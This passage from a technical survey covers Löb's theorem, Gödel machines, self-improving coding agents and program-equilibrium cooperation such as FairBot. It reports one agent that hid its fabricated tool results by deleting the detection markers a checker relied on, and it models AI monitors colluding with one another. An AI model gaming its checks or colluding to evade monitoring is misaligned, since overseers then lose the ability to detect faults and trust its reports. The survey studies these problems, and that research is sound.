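The proof needs only two rules. If T proves φ, it proves Bφ, and if T proves φ → ψ, it proves Bφ → Bψ.

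1. φ → (Bφ → φ) is a truth of logic, so T proves Bφ → B(Bφ → φ).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives Bφ → φ.
3. T has now proved Bφ → φ, so it also proves B(Bφ → φ).
4. By the assumption again, T proves φ.

This proof uses no self-referential sentence. Both rules hold if T can prove that the probabilities are coherent, but a logical inductor is coherent only in the limit, so applying the lemma to one requires further work. If B means provability in PA, the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because PA proves that B(Bφ → φ) and Bφ are equivalent. Some researchers hope to use the lemma instead of Löb's theorem when agents that reason with probabilities need to cooperate.

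In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), Payor also proposes a way for agents that use proofs to approve their successors. He returns to the programs that must accept chocolate and accept only successors that do the same. He calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and, for each successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good. Let X be a program that accepts chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is good. T can trivially prove that X is good, because X meets both conditions by definition, so X accepts itself. If T is sound, every program in a chain of successors that starts with X accepts chocolate.

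Payor calls this method brittle. X would reject a program that accepts Y based on a proof that a proof exists, because T can't in general derive "T proves φ" from "T proves that T proves φ".

### Reflective oracles

Randomness can also remove the contradictions of self-reference. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano used it in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M can toss coins and consult the same oracle. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

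Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

With such an oracle, players in a game can reason about opponents who are reasoning about them. No program can implement the oracle exactly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses versions that are computable in the limit, like Putnam's trial-and-error predicates. The paper describes limit-computable strategies that converge to an approximate equilibrium even when the players don't initially know which game they are playing. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

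### Agents that act

An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value can approve a successor without proving that the successor's decisions are good. Suppose a water tank will overflow tomorrow unless its valve is at the right one of two settings, and a long calculation would reveal which. The agent gives each setting a 50% probability of being right, so it has a 50% chance of success if it chooses now. If it leaves the choice to a successor that will have finished the calculation, it can expect success even though it doesn't know which setting the successor will choose.

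More generally, suppose the agent's estimate of each option's value equals the average of the estimates it expects its successor to have. The successor will choose whichever option then looks best. On average, the successor's highest estimate will be at least as high as the agent's current highest estimate, so leaving the choice to the successor is at least as good as choosing now. A logical inductor's expectations satisfy this averaging condition in the limit. This result also requires that the successor has the same goal and that delay does no harm.

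Apart from the results that Demski and colleagues sketch, much of the research on tiling consists of forum posts, drafts and lectures. LessWrong's index page *Tiling Agents* lists examples from 2013 to 2025.

One tiling theorem, from 2018, concerns an agent that uses logical induction to choose between two actions each day. In the limit, the agent expects to do at least as well by making its own choices as by handing control to another program for a fixed number of days. The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

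- The agent's goal is a known, computable function of its actions, so it can calculate what would have happened if it had acted differently.
- The other program chooses its actions quickly and without using the agent's probabilities, so the agent can in effect work out those actions in advance. A more capable successor would not meet this condition.
- The agent comes to value "whatever I do next" as highly as the particular action it will take, even if something else controlled its last few actions. Its estimates must also converge at a rate that can be bounded efficiently.

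The last assumption fails if the environment predicts which of two actions the agent will take and rewards only the other one. The agent then expects no reward from "whatever I do next". But it can't tell which action it will take, so each particular action seems to have a 50% chance of a reward. It would therefore have a reason to hand control to a program that the environment isn't predicting.

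The theorem also doesn't extend to a period of control that keeps getting longer. The agent's trust in each additional day adds an error, and although each error shrinks towards zero, the number of errors keeps growing. A commenter on Payor's post suggested requiring the chance of failure to shrink with each generation. If it starts at 0.1% and halves each time, the total risk is at most 0.2%, however long the chain. Payor replied that the agent would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. He considers logical induction the best available source of computable probabilities, but notes that it allows any finite number of them to be badly wrong.

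Acting also makes errors harder to correct. If an inductor misjudges a calculation, a proof eventually exposes the mistake and traders profit from it. If an agent wrongly believes that an option is terrible, it never takes that option, so it may never get evidence against its belief. This is especially likely when the option is to rewrite its own code. Estimates for actions that the agent almost never takes are also unstable, because computing them requires dividing by a very small probability.

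Garrabrant and colleagues did not present logical induction as a way to make decisions. Their algorithm doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, and it is far too slow to use. A predictor can also be wrong for a trillion days and still satisfy every theorem about its limiting behavior. If an agent approves a bad successor on one of those days, it may not get another chance to choose.

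## Gödel machines and self-improvement by testing

An agent that gets only one chance to choose a successor has good reason to require proof. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Several recent AI systems use the name but replace the proof with a test.

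### How the machine works

The machine has a single life, divided into time steps. Its goal is usually to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of that life. Its initial program has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the environment. A proof searcher runs alongside it and uses axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
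- which events bring rewards, and what computations cost
- what the designers know about the environment, including any probabilities
- the initial program itself, which can contain its own description for the same reason that a quine can print itself
- the utility function, which defines the goal
- standard arithmetic and probability theory.

The search for a rewrite runs as follows.

1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, so they can't produce an invalid one. One instruction records part of the machine's current memory as a theorem, which lets proofs use observations.
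2. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code.
3. A checking routine looks for a "target theorem", which states that switching to the replacement at a certain time has higher utility than continuing with the current code.
4. If the searcher finds a proof of this in time, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite everything, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

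The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. If a 100-bit program would find a proof in a million steps, the search could take about 2^100 times as long, a factor of roughly 10^30. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite is useful.

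### What "optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, switching to a replacement that passes the check has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This follows because the current code would keep searching, so the utility of keeping it already includes every rewrite it might make later.

Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. Rewrite A would double this rate. In 10 hours the proof searcher would find rewrite B, which would triple the original rate. If A deletes the searcher, switching to A earns 200 points, while waiting for B earns 10 + 270 = 280, so the target theorem is false. If A keeps the searcher and it still finds B in 10 hours, switching to A earns 20 + 270 = 290, so the theorem is true.

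"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a replacement is the best program for the task, or that the machine will ever find a replacement, so a Gödel machine that never rewrites itself is also consistent with it.

The theorem also requires the machine's axioms to be sound, at least about target theorems, and not just consistent. Suppose a machine with unlimited time and memory has consistent axioms, all true except ¬Con(PA), the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Today only, it can commit to searching for a contradiction in PA, and it will earn 1,000 points if it ever finds one. Any other program would earn at most 10 points. The machine can prove that the search will succeed, so it switches to the search, runs it forever and earns nothing.

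### Where Gödel's limit lies

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. For example, suppose such a machine spends part of each day checking whether a search for a contradiction in its axioms has succeeded, because missing a contradiction would bring an enormous penalty. If the axioms are consistent, deleting this check would save time at no risk. But a proof that the deletion is useful would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem, the machine can't prove that from the axioms themselves.

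If a machine has a limited lifetime, the question is only whether a contradiction will turn up within a certain number of steps. The axioms can settle that, but the machine may run out of time before it finds the proof. For a real machine, lack of time is probably a more important limit than incompleteness.

Schmidhuber replies that these restrictions shouldn't worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This is true of people who use the same axioms and insist on proof. But engineers regularly improve programs on weaker grounds than proof, and a program can do that too.

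### Whether a switch requires trust in later proofs

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the first rewrite's utility includes the effects of all later ones, so a proof of the target theorem covers them too. He describes the theorem correctly, but the machine still has to prove it.

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher will find later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. Each rewrite will come with a proof from the machine's axioms, but the machine can't conclude from this that they will all be good without the reflection principle for those axioms, so it faces the Löbian obstacle.

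Some rewrites avoid this difficulty. Suppose pressing a lever always earns the maximum possible reward, and the current code is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. The machine can prove that it should start pressing the lever at once, whatever its searcher might find later. It could also switch to a faster searcher that makes the same later rewrites at the same moments but leaves more time for the problem solver. It would then need to prove only that the new version does at least as well as the old one.

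### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

In 2012 Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, published a paper on how to implement the design. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described the construction of an actual machine as "currently ongoing work". Programmers had largely abandoned self-modifying code as error-prone, but he thought that advances in automated reasoning could let a machine decide when and how to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the systems built on those agents don't search for proofs, so they aren't full Gödel machines either.

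The search is extremely slow, and useful target theorems are hard to prove even in principle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI programmer that might benefit from a new testing tool. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Whether it helps depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which the answer follows.

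### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system modifies coding agents, which consist of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. It starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
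3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The language model and the procedure for choosing parents and managing the archive stay fixed, so the system rewrites much less of itself than a Gödel machine could. After 80 rounds, its best score had risen from 20% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. The best openly available agent designed by people scored 51% on the same tasks with the same language model. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of using the model as significant.

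The changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing and editing part of a file instead of the whole file, and trying again after a failed attempt. They also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best one scored 59.5%. The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

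### The Huxley–Gödel Machine and newer systems

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system chooses which agent to modify by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two offspring pass 4 and 2, while agent B passes 5 and its two offspring pass 6 and 7. A has the higher score, but its clade has passed 12 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18, so the system is more likely to modify B next.

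Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that anyone who knew the true long-term value of each clade could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no resources and that every modification takes the same amount. These assumptions remove most of what makes the original problem hard. The system also has to estimate the values from test results, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

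The main results of the two systems are:

| System | Benchmark | Before | After | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% | About 2 weeks |
| Darwin | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% | Not stated |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8,000 task evaluations |
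| Huxley | Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The rows for different systems aren't directly comparable because the systems used different language models. When Wang and colleagues ran both systems with the same models on the 60 tasks, the Darwin design reached 53.3% and took 1,231 CPU-hours. The other system took much less time, but the scores differed by only two tasks.

Newer designs appeared throughout 2026. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, uses "comparative evolution". According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Mendel machine scored 78.3% on the 60 tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, again with a different language model. The same paper describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators along with the agents, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for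 Coding Agents* (2026) aims to remove the evaluation step.

The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has lost much of its credibility. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Contamination alone doesn't easily explain the Darwin system's gains, since the language model was the same before and after. Better tools might, however, help a model use memorized solutions. Wang and colleagues also tested their best agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench-Live Lite, where it scored 27.0% against the previous best of 24.7%.

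### What a system gives up by testing

Incompleteness doesn't prevent a system from improving itself if it accepts changes on evidence. Such a system can adopt a rewrite whose value no proof could establish. It can also adopt a harmful one, so it gives up the guarantee that a Gödel machine with sound axioms would have. (No automatic gate accepts all improvements and nothing else, whichever method it uses.)

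Luck is one source of error. If a system tries many agents and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to pick one that happened to suit the test tasks. The Darwin system's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but its best agent scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark.

A system can also raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't run. Their checker looked for markers that the model copied when it faked a result. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model still invented results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Requiring a proof of improvement would not have prevented this if the utility function had been the checker's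 score, because removing the markers did raise that score.

Schmidhuber had already worked on improvement by testing in the 1990s, with a "success-story algorithm" that undid changes that weren't followed by faster rewards. He turned to proof partly because some changes can't be tested in advance. Measuring how a rewrite affects a machine's total lifetime reward, for example, would take the machine's whole life. The Darwin and Huxley systems can rely on tests because they can reset a programming task and leave a bad agent unused in the archive, but neither is possible for a change with irreversible effects.

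### Self-improvement by adding axioms

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (October 2026), Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues argue that a Gödel machine can't be open-ended because its initial axioms must certify every change. They propose that a reasoner instead build a series of successively richer frameworks. Each must preserve the valid reasoning of the previous one and settle at least one question it left undecidable.

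Their criticism of the Gödel machine is partly right, since the machine can't adopt an improvement unless its axioms can certify it. But they go too far in claiming that it is confined to what follows from those axioms. Its proofs can also use recorded observations, and it can run an experiment if it proves that the expected net benefit is positive.

Hegelich and colleagues call their use of Gödel's theorems an engineering heuristic, but also claim that incompleteness forces an intelligent system to build successor frameworks. The theorems don't imply this, because a consistent formal system can leave questions undecided forever. Also, most ambiguity that an AI system meets comes from missing information, so new observations can resolve it without new axioms.

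Hegelich and colleagues' two conditions don't ensure that a new framework is better. PA + ¬Con(PA) meets both, although its extra axiom is false. They accept that an extension may fail or introduce inconsistencies, and they leave the choice between extensions to a higher level of the system. That level would need a criterion beyond these two conditions to select PA + Con(PA) instead.

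## Löb's theorem in cooperation and in decisions

So far, Löb's theorem has mostly prevented reasoners from proving useful results, but it can also supply proofs that seem impossible to get. If a program will take an action whenever PA proves that it will, and PA can verify this from the program's code, then by Löb's theorem PA proves that the program will take the action. Two programs can use such proofs to cooperate, but such a proof can also lead a program choosing between two sums of money to take the smaller one.

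### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Standard game theory predicts that both will defect in a single game, although both would do better if they cooperated.

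Now suppose the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004. One option is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by submitting something else, because the remaining copy would defect. But if one programmer adds even a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect.

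A more flexible program could run its opponent's code and copy whatever the opponent does. Against another program of this kind, the simulation never ends, because the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. (Caspar Oesterheld avoided this in 2019 with a program that sometimes cooperates at random without simulating anything, so the chain eventually stops.)

### FairBot

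In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each copy's move seems to depend on the other moving first. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

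1. If PA proves C, FairBot cooperates, so C is true.
2. PA can verify step 1 from FairBot's code, so PA proves □C → C.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and FairBot therefore cooperates.

Bárász and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The two programs don't need identical code. Let A be the statement that one version of FairBot cooperates with a different version, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If PA proves "A and B", each version can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium between programs. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets at most 1 point instead of 2.

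The two versions can use different formal systems. A FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with one that uses PA + Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other. However, the first FairBot can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. That opponent will defect, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it will cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot does defect against that program, because no proof of the program's cooperation exists. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses PA + Con(PA) for this second check, and it cooperates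 with FairBot and with itself.

### Searches of limited length

The original FairBot has to consider infinitely many possible proofs, so no real program can implement it. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and therefore always finishes. He proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which he published in a journal in 2019. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose that T proves the following for every k:

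if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then, for some threshold, T proves that p(k) is true for every k above it. The theorem has four conditions:

- T can represent every computable function.
- T can write the number k with about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- Proofs in T can introduce abbreviations.
- f(k) grows fast enough. How fast depends on how much longer a proof gets when T verifies it from within. If the length grows only in proportion, f(k) has to grow faster than log k.

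For FairBot, f(k) is k, which grows fast enough. The logarithm appears because a single general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k takes little more than writing k down. A limit of a billion characters, for example, takes only 30 binary digits to write. Any large enough limit therefore leaves room for the proof.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two such programs would do. About 95% predicted that the searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect. The paper, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also describes CUPOD, a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD prove that they will defect, and so they do, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot.

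Searching through all strings in order takes exponentially long. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so programs that try the right proof first can finish almost at once. The programs also don't need to be certain that the other will cooperate. Suppose each cooperates with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least q. With large enough search limits, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

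### A machine-checked version

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Lean formalisation of games between programs with limited proof searches. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation's 159,000 lines. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so readers mainly need to examine ten definitions and trust an existing library of logic.

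Critch and colleagues had assumed that their proof system had certain properties. Duclaux and colleagues instead chose a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and proved what they needed without using abbreviations. The earlier assumption was that verifying a proof of n characters within the system takes a proof of length proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues replaced it with a proved bound that grows like n^16. This bound is enough because the argument requires verifying only proofs whose length is roughly a power of log k. But it guarantees cooperation only when the limit k is very large, since (log₂ k)^16 stays above k until k reaches about 10^32. If the true length is closer to Critch's estimate, much smaller limits would be enough.

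The formalisation also shows that, at least in this proof system, when the bounded FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

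Nine of the 78 pairings in the main table remain open. Their outcomes depend on whether the system can prove, in about n characters, that no proof of n characters ends in a contradiction. Pudlák's short consistency proofs don't settle this, because their length may grow as a higher power of n.

### Cooperation as collusion

Developers may rely on AI systems to monitor or debate one another, and such checks fail if the systems collude. Duclaux and colleagues model this collusion as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the bad outcome. Each program gets partial information about which of eight programs it faces, and cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

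Programs cooperated more when they had more information about their opponents. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up fully cooperating. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, and those that required certainty needed full transparency.

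They conclude that designers of such checks should consider what AI systems can learn about one another. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the thresholds depend on the eight programs and on the measure of similarity between them. With a different measure, the threshold for 50% confidence was 0.07. The model also assumes that each system is tempted to report the other. Two systems that both preferred to collude would not need to inspect each other first.

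### The five-and-ten problem

The formalisation exposed an error in the 2022 paper's account of a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but with a large enough limit it defects against every opponent. If it proves that it will defect, then "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" follows, because a conditional with a false first half is true. So a proof that it will defect makes it defect, and by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

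An agent can make the same mistake when it plays against nobody. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

"if I take $5, I get $x, and if I take $10, I get $y",

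where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose that PA proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take $10.
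3. So if PA proves P, P is true. PA can verify this from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the agent takes $5.

More thinking would not help the agent, because P is true. The design is at fault because it treats "if I take $10, I get $0" as a forecast of what taking $10 would bring, when the statement is true only because the agent won't take it. The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* points out that the design contains the hidden rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". FairBot follows a similar rule, but with a better action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that an adversary could control such an agent by showing it a proof of this kind.

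Another post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the argument needs an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. The agent above considers nine statements, but its design is still lopsided because a proof can only lead it to take $5. If $5 were the default and a proof could only lead it to take $10, the same reasoning would make it take $10.

### Proposed repairs

The agent could instead search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that proves any such statement. In this example it would take $10, because the statement with x = 5 and y = 10 has a short proof from the environment's code. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that in a complicated environment, a proof that works through the code may be long, while a self-fulfilling proof can skip those details and stay short.

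Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its own action doesn't reliably help either. Suppose a robot is confident that it will turn left and that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Even if the path on the right is better, the robot will expect turning right to go badly, because a damaged robot does badly at most things.

The agent could also try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this repair for agents that use logical induction, which have a similar problem. However, taking an action rarely and unpredictably can have different results from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read his source code. The guard might get away with an occasional random theft, but the employer wouldn't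 hire him if the code showed that he stole as a policy.

Under the "chicken rule", if the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose PA proved "if I take $10, I get $0". PA also proves "if I take $10, I get $10" from the environment's code, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10. The agent would then take $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, it therefore doesn't prove "if I take $10, I get $0". But an agent with a limited search has to combine the two proofs into a proof that it doesn't take $10 before the search ends, which may be impossible in a complicated environment. The rule is also dangerous if the agent's axioms are false, because a mistaken proof that it will never take a disastrous action would make it take that action.

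*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent reason about a copy of itself whose action has been replaced. The copy that takes $10 gets $10, whatever the original agent does. This solves the problem, but it can fail when others predict the agent from its code. An agent that played FairBot this way would hold FairBot's choice fixed, conclude that defecting earns one more point, and defect. FairBot would then find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. Critch explains that the agent could never have earned the extra point, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

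### Real systems

Unlike FairBot, language models don't choose actions by searching for proofs. Reading a model's weights is also very different from reading FairBot's code, and nobody can currently prove from a large model's weights that it will cooperate in a given situation. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that research on the internal workings of neural networks will help. Two copies of one model might be able to cooperate using something closer to Tennenholtz's test, since they only need to recognise each other.

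Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem because people find the choice trivial, but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how an agent that can predict its own action should evaluate the alternatives. They don't expect intelligent machines to get stuck on the problem.

Critch and colleagues apply their results to institutions that can inspect each other's rules and staff. They suggest that institutions about to become more transparent should first adopt a policy like FairBot's, because two institutions that each cooperate unless they can predict the other's defection may both end up defecting. The analogy is loose because an institution, unlike a submitted program, can change its decision after the inspection.

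Language models can, however, write programs that play on their behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict and classify such programs, and had models submit their own in repeated games and in simulated evolution. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the model's own payoff, and others were deceptive. A model that judges a program by reading its code can be deceived by one that only looks cooperative. A program that requires a proof of cooperation avoids this risk if its proof system is sound, but it will also reject cooperative opponents whose code is too complex for it to analyse.
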